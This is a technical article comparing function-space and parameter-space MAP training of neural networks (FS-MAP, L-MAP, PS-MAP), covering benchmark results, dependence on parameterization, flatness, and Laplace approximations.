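They first trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 units on eight regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets. They used Gaussian noise as the evaluation inputs, which was reasonable because the real inputs were standardized and had few dimensions. The test errors below are normalized, with standard errors over six runs.

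| Dataset | PS-MAP | L-MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | .329 ± .033 | .352 ± .040 |
| Concrete | .272 ± .016 | .261 ± .013 |
| Energy | .042 ± .003 | .041 ± .002 |
| Naval | .032 ± .005 | .018 ± .002 |
| Power | .219 ± .006 | .218 ± .005 |
| Protein | .584 ± .005 | .580 ± .005 |
| Red wine | .851 ± .029 | .792 ± .031 |
| White wine | .758 ± .013 | .714 ± .017 |

L-MAP had the lower error on seven of the eight datasets. If the methods were equally good and the results on each dataset were independent, L-MAP would win on at least seven about 3.5% of the time. But most of the differences are small. Treating the two methods' runs as independent, the difference is more than twice its standard error only on Naval, where the error fell by 44%, and on white wine. The gains on Energy, Power, Concrete and Protein are well within the error bars, as is the loss on Boston.

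### L-MAP on images

Qiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, to classify images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing). They tried white noise, the training images, and images from another dataset as evaluation inputs. The other dataset was CIFAR-100 (similar photographs of other kinds of objects) for CIFAR-10 and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) for FashionMNIST. Calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right.

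| Method and evaluation inputs | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-MAP | 95.4% ± .1 | 2.5% ± .1 | 93.9% ± .1 | 4.0% ± .1 |
| L-MAP, noise | 95.3% ± .1 | 3.0% ± .1 | 94.0% ± .0 | 4.0% ± .2 |
| L-MAP, training images | 95.6% ± .1 | 2.6% ± .0 | 93.8% ± .1 | 4.3% ± .2 |
| L-MAP, other dataset | 95.5% ± .1 | 1.4% ± .1 | 94.1% ± .1 | 4.1% ± .1 |

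L-MAP barely changed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error fell by almost half with CIFAR-100 as the evaluation inputs, stayed about the same with the training images, and rose with noise. On FashionMNIST, no choice of evaluation inputs improved calibration, but selective prediction improved from 98.6% to 99.2% with all three choices. Selective prediction measures accuracy when a classifier may decline to answer the cases it is least sure of, so a classifier can score well by ranking the cases correctly even if its stated confidence is too high.

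The calibration gain on CIFAR-10 also grew with the number of evaluation images per training step. Qiu and colleagues report an error of 2.2% with 8 images, 1.4% with 128 and 1.2% with 512. On FashionMNIST, the error stayed between 4.1% and 4.4% over the same range. (The appendix text names FashionMNIST as the dataset where more images help, but its numbers show the improvement on CIFAR-10.)

Two further tests gave similar results. In the first, Qiu and colleagues took a larger network, a ResNet-50 already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and trained it further on CIFAR-10. L-MAP reduced the calibration error from 2.6% ± 0.2 to 2.1% ± 0.1, with accuracy at 96.4% against 96.3%. In the second, they took the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a set of images that other researchers collected later. Both methods were 89.2% accurate, but the calibration error was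 4.1% ± 0.5 for L-MAP and 6.2% ± 0.3 for PS-MAP. L-MAP was also slightly more robust on CIFAR-10 when a fraction of the training labels was random.

The penalty worked as intended. When Qiu and colleagues moved the weights in 20 random directions, the training loss on both image datasets rose more slowly around L-MAP's solutions than around PS-MAP's. They also trained a small network on Two Moons, an artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes, to check that one random perturbation per training step was enough. With a strong penalty, L-MAP greatly reduced the sum of 𝒥's eigenvalues compared with PS-MAP. In another demonstration, too strong a penalty produced a function close to zero that badly underfitted the data.

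### Extra tuning and extra images

L-MAP has one more adjustable setting than PS-MAP, the penalty strength λ, and is identical to PS-MAP when λ = 0. On the UCI datasets, Qiu and colleagues used held-out training data to choose among five strengths of weight decay for both methods and five values of λ for L-MAP, so L-MAP had up to 25 combinations and PS-MAP had five. The paper compares L-MAP only with PS-MAP, but adding a different regularizer to PS-MAP might also have helped. For calibration, another natural comparison would be to divide the classifier's outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data, a common correction that takes little compute.

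L-MAP reached its best calibration error, 1.4%, with the help of unlabeled CIFAR-100 images that PS-MAP never received. When both methods had only the CIFAR-10 training images, their calibration errors were 2.6% and 2.5%. The improvement therefore comes from the penalty and the extra images together, and the experiment does not show whether another way of using those images would have worked as well.

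This result also fits poorly with the idea that p_X should reflect the inputs at test time. CIFAR-10's training images resemble its test images more than CIFAR-100's images do, but using them did not improve calibration. One possible explanation is that L-MAP makes the classifier less confident on unfamiliar images. The derivative of an output with respect to the last layer's weights is the vector of features entering that layer, so the penalty tends to shrink those features and, with them, the outputs that determine confidence. A penalty can have this effect without bringing training closer to the most likely function. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the exact difference between FS-MAP and PS-MAP matters less without a well-motivated prior.

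### Later tests

These results are all from 2023 and come from small benchmarks. There seems to be no published test of L-MAP itself from 2025 or 2026, though related methods have appeared.

*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) analyses a penalty on the squared derivatives of a network's output with respect to its inner weights, averaged over the training inputs. L-MAP penalizes the same quantity when p_X is the training set, except that it also includes the outer weights. The analysis is theoretical and treats the penalty as a common regularizer, alongside weight decay and input noise.

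The closest work on large language models seeks flat minima directly. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) covers fine-tuning in which the change to each weight matrix is a product of two small matrices. Its method looks for the weight perturbation that raises the loss most, transfers it to one of the small matrices, and trains the model to keep the loss low there. That loss depends on the correct answers in the training data, whereas L-MAP's penalty uses no answers and measures how far the outputs move, so success with one method would be little evidence about the other.

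*Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Large Vision–Language Model Priors* (Hao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent test of a function-space penalty. It builds on the other function-space method of 2023, by Rudner and colleagues, which penalizes a network's outputs at a set of extra inputs. The penalty comes from a Gaussian prior under which images with similar features should receive similar outputs. Hao and colleagues use a vision-language model to describe a few training images and write prompts for an image generator, which produces the extra inputs. A second large model with fixed weights supplies the features.

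On four image benchmarks, Hao and colleagues report better predictions and more reliable uncertainty estimates than parameter-space and function-space baselines, especially when training data are scarce or the task is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The method needs no additional dataset, but the large models it uses add information from their own training data, so the methods being compared again differ in more than the form of the penalty. The result supports the view that a function-space method benefits from an informative prior, but it is only indirect evidence about L-MAP, which keeps the ordinary prior on the weights and penalizes the function's sensitivity to them.

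## Is dependence on parameterization a serious flaw of ordinary training?

Two people can use the same model, the same prior over functions and the same data, yet get different predictions from PS-MAP because one wrote a weight as θ and the other as 1/θ. Qiu and colleagues warn that predictions can change dramatically as a result. This choice of notation carries no information about the world, so it should not affect predictions. The best value of 1/θ should be the inverse of the best value of θ, a property called equivariance, which PS-MAP lacks.

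The problem also affects calculations made after training. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network and computed its Laplace marginal likelihood, an estimate of how probable the data are under the whole model, which people use to choose between models. Its logarithm was −212.7 ± 3.4. When they rewrote the same network with weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of a weight vector separately, the naive calculation gave −227.1 ± 3.6, even though the network's fit to the data was −143.4 both times. The choice between this network and a rival model with a value of −220 would therefore depend on which parameterization was used.

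### Nobody changes coordinates during training

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the flaw matters much in practice. "We are not reparametrizing our models on the fly," they write, and researchers developed today's models and training methods in the standard parameterization.

Testing on held-out data explains why PS-MAP works. Engineers use such data to tune the strength of weight decay, and they would have dropped it if shrinking the usual weights had made predictions worse. A penalty that pushes weights away from zero, as PS-MAP's does in the coordinates 1/θ, has no comparable track record.

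But a good record does not make the result the most probable function. In the first section's example, a bump has height h = exp(θ), and θ has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1.2. If a height of 1 predicted well in many applications, that would be a reason to keep the penalty on θ², or would suggest that the prior was wrong. The density over heights under that prior would still peak at 0.24.

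Dependence on parameterization matters little to someone who regards weight decay simply as a useful penalty, because rewriting a loss in new coordinates does not change which function minimizes it. It becomes a problem when someone claims that this minimum is the most probable answer.

People change coordinates between models, for instance by storing a variance as its logarithm or adopting weight normalization. They then often put a standard penalty on the new parameters instead of converting the old penalty, and this changes the prior. If the new parameter is half the old weight, giving it the same Gaussian prior quadruples the old weight's prior variance. Kristiadi and colleagues make a similar point about two common ways of scaling the weights of very wide networks, which they regard as different models with different priors. FS-MAP would not remove such a difference, because the prior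 over functions has changed.

Gradient descent also makes ordinary training depend on the parameterization. A small step in θ changes h by −ηh² · dL/dh, where L is the loss and η the step size, while a step taken directly in h changes it by −η · dL/dh. At h = 0.1, the first change is a hundred times smaller. If many functions fit the data equally well, the optimizer's path can determine which one training reaches. FS-MAP changes the objective, but this dependence remains with an ordinary optimizer.

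The appeal to experience is weakest for new models. Someone fitting a decay process can use either the rate or its inverse, the average lifetime, and may have no past tuning that favours one over the other. The choice matters most when there are few data.

### A peak that stays in place

Kristiadi and colleagues answer the objection with geometry. A metric is a rule for the length of a small parameter change. It consists of a positive-definite matrix G(θ) at each point, and the squared length of the change dθ is dθᵀG dθ. As with 𝒥 in FS-MAP, dividing by √det G gives the probability per unit of volume:

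q_G(θ) = q(θ) / √det G(θ)

Most people use the identity matrix for G without mentioning it, and they leave out the denominator because it equals 1. When they change coordinates, they convert q but forget to convert G, so the peak moves. If they convert both, the two stretching factors cancel.

In the bump example, if equal steps in θ count as equally long, then G is 1 in the coordinate θ and 1/h² in the coordinate h, and before any data are seen the density peaks at h = 1 in both coordinates. If equal steps in height count as equally long instead, then G is h² in θ and 1 in h, and the peak is at h = 0.24 in both.

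PS-MAP and FS-MAP can therefore both be independent of parameterization, so invariance alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Invariance requires a choice of metric. In the usual practice, the coordinates implicitly set the metric, while the geometric treatment requires choosing it explicitly.

There can still be good reasons for a particular metric. If a user wins a prize only when the estimate falls within a tiny distance of the truth, the best guess is the peak of the density, but the user must first choose how to measure distance. If the prize depends on the outputs, the function-space matrix 𝒥 is the natural metric, though the user still has to choose the evaluation distribution p_X. If the parameter is a physical constant of interest for its own sake, distance along its own scale may make more sense.

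Another common choice is the Fisher metric, which measures how much a parameter change alters the predicted distribution of the data. In regression with Gaussian noise of known variance σ² and N training examples, the Fisher matrix is N/σ² times 𝒥 when p_X is the empirical distribution of the training inputs. Maximizing the posterior divided by the square root of the Fisher matrix's determinant therefore gives FS-MAP. The Wallace–Freeman estimator, from minimum message length theory, has the same form, so it selects the same function as FS-MAP in this setting.

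Kristiadi and colleagues object to building a metric on the weights from the Fisher matrix. In an overparameterized network this matrix is singular, so some changes to the weights have length zero, which a true metric does not allow. They do not discuss FS-MAP, but their objection applies to 𝒥 wherever it is singular. Adding jitter makes 𝒥 positive-definite, but part of the distance then measures changes in the weights themselves rather than differences between predictions.

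### L-MAP depends on the coordinates again

Jitter also breaks the cancellation that makes FS-MAP independent of coordinates. In new coordinates 𝒥 becomes Aᵀ𝒥A, where A is the matrix of derivatives dθ/dθ′, so adding jitter after the change gives Aᵀ𝒥A + εI. Exact cancellation would need Aᵀ(𝒥 + εI)A, which contains εAᵀA in place of εI.

L-MAP also depends on parameterization, because it adds Gaussian noise of equal variance to every weight. Noise with constant variance in θ does not have constant variance in exp(θ) or 1/θ, so the penalty changes with the coordinates.

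The size of the effect is easy to calculate for the bump. Let c be the average over p_X of the squared output of a bump of height 1. Then 𝒥 is ch² in the coordinate θ and c in the coordinate h. Without data, L-MAP maximizes one of these two expressions, depending on the coordinate:

In θ: −θ²/2.88 − (c/2ε) · exp(2θ)

In h: −log h − (log h)²/2.88 − c/2ε

In the second expression the penalty is constant, so it has no effect. With c/ε = 0.1, the first expression peaks at θ ≈ −0.115, or a height of about 0.89, and the second at about 0.24. These numbers and those in the table are derived from the formulas and are not findings of Qiu and colleagues' paper.

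| Method, before any data | Height when working in θ | Height when working in h |
|---|---|---|
| PS-MAP | 1 | 0.24 |
| FS-MAP | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FS-MAP with jitter, ε = c/100 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| L-MAP, ε = 10c | 0.89 | 0.24 |

L-MAP stays close to PS-MAP in θ because a large ε makes 𝒥 + εI almost a multiple of the identity matrix, which is PS-MAP's metric. A stronger penalty would lower the height further, but the height would reach FS-MAP's 0.24 only if ε equaled 𝒥 at the solution. L-MAP's derivation assumes that ε is much larger than 𝒥.

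Converting the jitter and the noise along with the coordinates would restore invariance, and L-MAP would then give 0.89 in both columns. But this would single out θ as the coordinate in which the noise has equal variance, and someone would have to justify that choice.

In small ReLU networks, L-MAP's penalty can coincide with weight decay. For the network w₁ · ReLU(w₂x) with positive w₂, L-MAP penalizes the trace of 𝒥, which is proportional to w₁² + w₂², so L-MAP is the same as PS-MAP with stronger weight decay.

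### Flat in which coordinates?

Qiu and colleagues list flatter minima as a benefit of FS-MAP, but flatness also depends on the parameterization. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows two ways to make a minimum sharper or flatter without changing the function.

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes. Suppose the network w₁ · ReLU(w₂x) should have slope 1 for positive x, and its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and zero loss. But the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvatures, is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero.

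Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. One uses the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum with non-zero weight matrices, so it can't be used to rank them. Another definition uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer's weights until they are within that distance of zero, and enlarge the second layer's weights to compensate. This leaves the function unchanged, but the neighbourhood now includes a network with constant output and, usually, a high loss.

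The other way is to change coordinates. This multiplies the curvature at a minimum by the square of the derivative of the old coordinate with respect to the new one. For the bump, the curvature along θ is h² times the curvature along h, so a minimum at h = 0.1 looks a hundred times flatter in θ than in h.

This matters for the regression experiment in which FS-MAP found flatter minima. The model was a sum of waves with coefficients tanh(θᵢ), and Qiu and colleagues measured curvature along the θᵢ. If one uses the coefficients themselves as coordinates, the model is linear in them, so the Hessian of its squared error is the same everywhere and all solutions, including those of PS-MAP, are equally flat. FS-MAP still has lower test error, but flatness in these coordinates cannot explain it.

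Kristiadi and colleagues reply that one can measure flatness consistently by including the metric G, replacing the Hessian H with G⁻¹H. A change of coordinates multiplies H and G by matching factors, so the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum do not change. With a metric that treats equal steps in θ as equally long, FS-MAP's minima in the wave model are flatter whichever coordinates one uses.

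The answer still depends on the metric. If G is 𝒥 with the training inputs as p_X, then H is roughly proportional to G at minima that fit the data well, so all such minima where 𝒥 is non-singular are about equally flat. The choice of metric also affects comparisons between optimizers. When Kristiadi and colleagues took the metric from the optimizer, Adam's minima were much sharper than those of stochastic gradient descent.

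Qiu et al.'s correction does not handle rescaling, and they leave such symmetries to future work. Rescaling (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) gives another point in the same coordinates. With the identity matrix as the metric, the two curvature sums are still 2 and about 100.

### Averaging instead of maximizing

The posterior average does not require choosing a metric, because it uses the probability of each region rather than the height of a density. Wolpert pointed out that one can compute this average by integrating over the weights, without his correction term.

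One way to compute such an average is Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves the weights slightly up the log posterior and adds random noise. After enough steps, the visited weights are approximately a sample from the posterior. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *On Equivalences between Weight and Function-Space Langevin Dynamics*, prove that for several kinds of model, including a simplified neural network, this procedure is equivalent to one that moves through the space of functions. In their simulations of ordinary networks with two or three layers and hidden widths from 20 to 500, the predictions appeared to approach the function posterior at a similar rate whatever the width.

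Sampling large networks takes a lot of computation, and approximations that need less can bring back the dependence on coordinates. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian over the weights, centred on the trained values. In the earlier ReLU network with weights (1, 1), raising one weight by t and lowering the other by t changes the slope from 1 to 1 − t². The slope does not change to first order in t, so the data do not restrict the Gaussian in this direction, and only the prior sets its width there. But a sample with t = 1 has slope zero and no longer fits the data.

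Roy and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why the Laplace approximation often underfits. In one of their tests, it underfit less as they added training data, which reduced the number of such directions. A common alternative, the linearized Laplace approximation, replaces the network with its first-order expansion. In the example, this keeps the slope at 1 for every t, so the sample still fits. Roy and colleagues instead keep the original network and take many small random steps, recalculating at each step which directions change the function. They report that this consistently improved the fit of the approximate posterior.

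*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) deals with a related problem. People often set the strength of the Gaussian prior by maximizing the Laplace marginal likelihood, but for ReLU networks the result depends on how the weights are scaled. Pal and Rai derive a formula for the two-weight network. If the sum of squared inputs is 100 times the noise variance, the formula gives a prior precision (the inverse of the variance) of about 0.50 for weights (1, 1) and 0.010 for weights (10, 0.1). The two networks make identical predictions, but their uncertainty estimates would differ.

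Pal and Rai rescale each hidden unit to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights, set by a number γ between 0 and 1, before fitting the Gaussian. For any fixed γ, the result no longer depends on the original scaling. Different values of γ can give different results, so they choose γ by maximizing the marginal likelihood as well. The method removes the dependence on ReLU rescaling but not on other changes of coordinates.

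Weight decay already limits this particular ambiguity. Among all positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1, the sum w₁² + w₂² is smallest at (1, 1), so training that fully minimizes the regularized loss gives this network balanced weights.

### Stating preferences about functions

If the real concern is that a prior on weights says little about functions, one can put the desired behaviour of the function into the prior directly. Rudner and colleagues do this with their penalty on a network's outputs at extra inputs, called context points. For a single output, this penalty and weight decay together are

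(τ_f/2) · fᵀK⁻¹f + (τ_θ/2) · Σ θ²

Here f is the list of outputs at the context points, and τ_f and τ_θ set the strengths of the two penalties. The matrix K describes how similar the context points are, based on the features that a fixed network computes. The first penalty favours outputs near zero, which for a classifier means low confidence, and it also favours similar outputs for similar inputs. For two context points with the same feature vector of length 1, K has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The first penalty is then three times as large for outputs of 1 and −1 as for outputs of 1 and 1.

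A user can thus specify caution on unfamiliar inputs, which neither weight decay nor the determinant in FS-MAP expresses directly. In tests that included machine-learning safety benchmarks, Rudner and colleagues report well-calibrated uncertainty and near-perfect detection of inputs whose content differs from the training data.

The method is not invariant either. The penalty on outputs has the same value in all coordinates, but the method still maximizes a density over weights, and a change of coordinates would introduce the usual stretching factor into that density. The method does give the user more control over which functions the prior favours, which can be useful even to someone who never plans to change coordinates.
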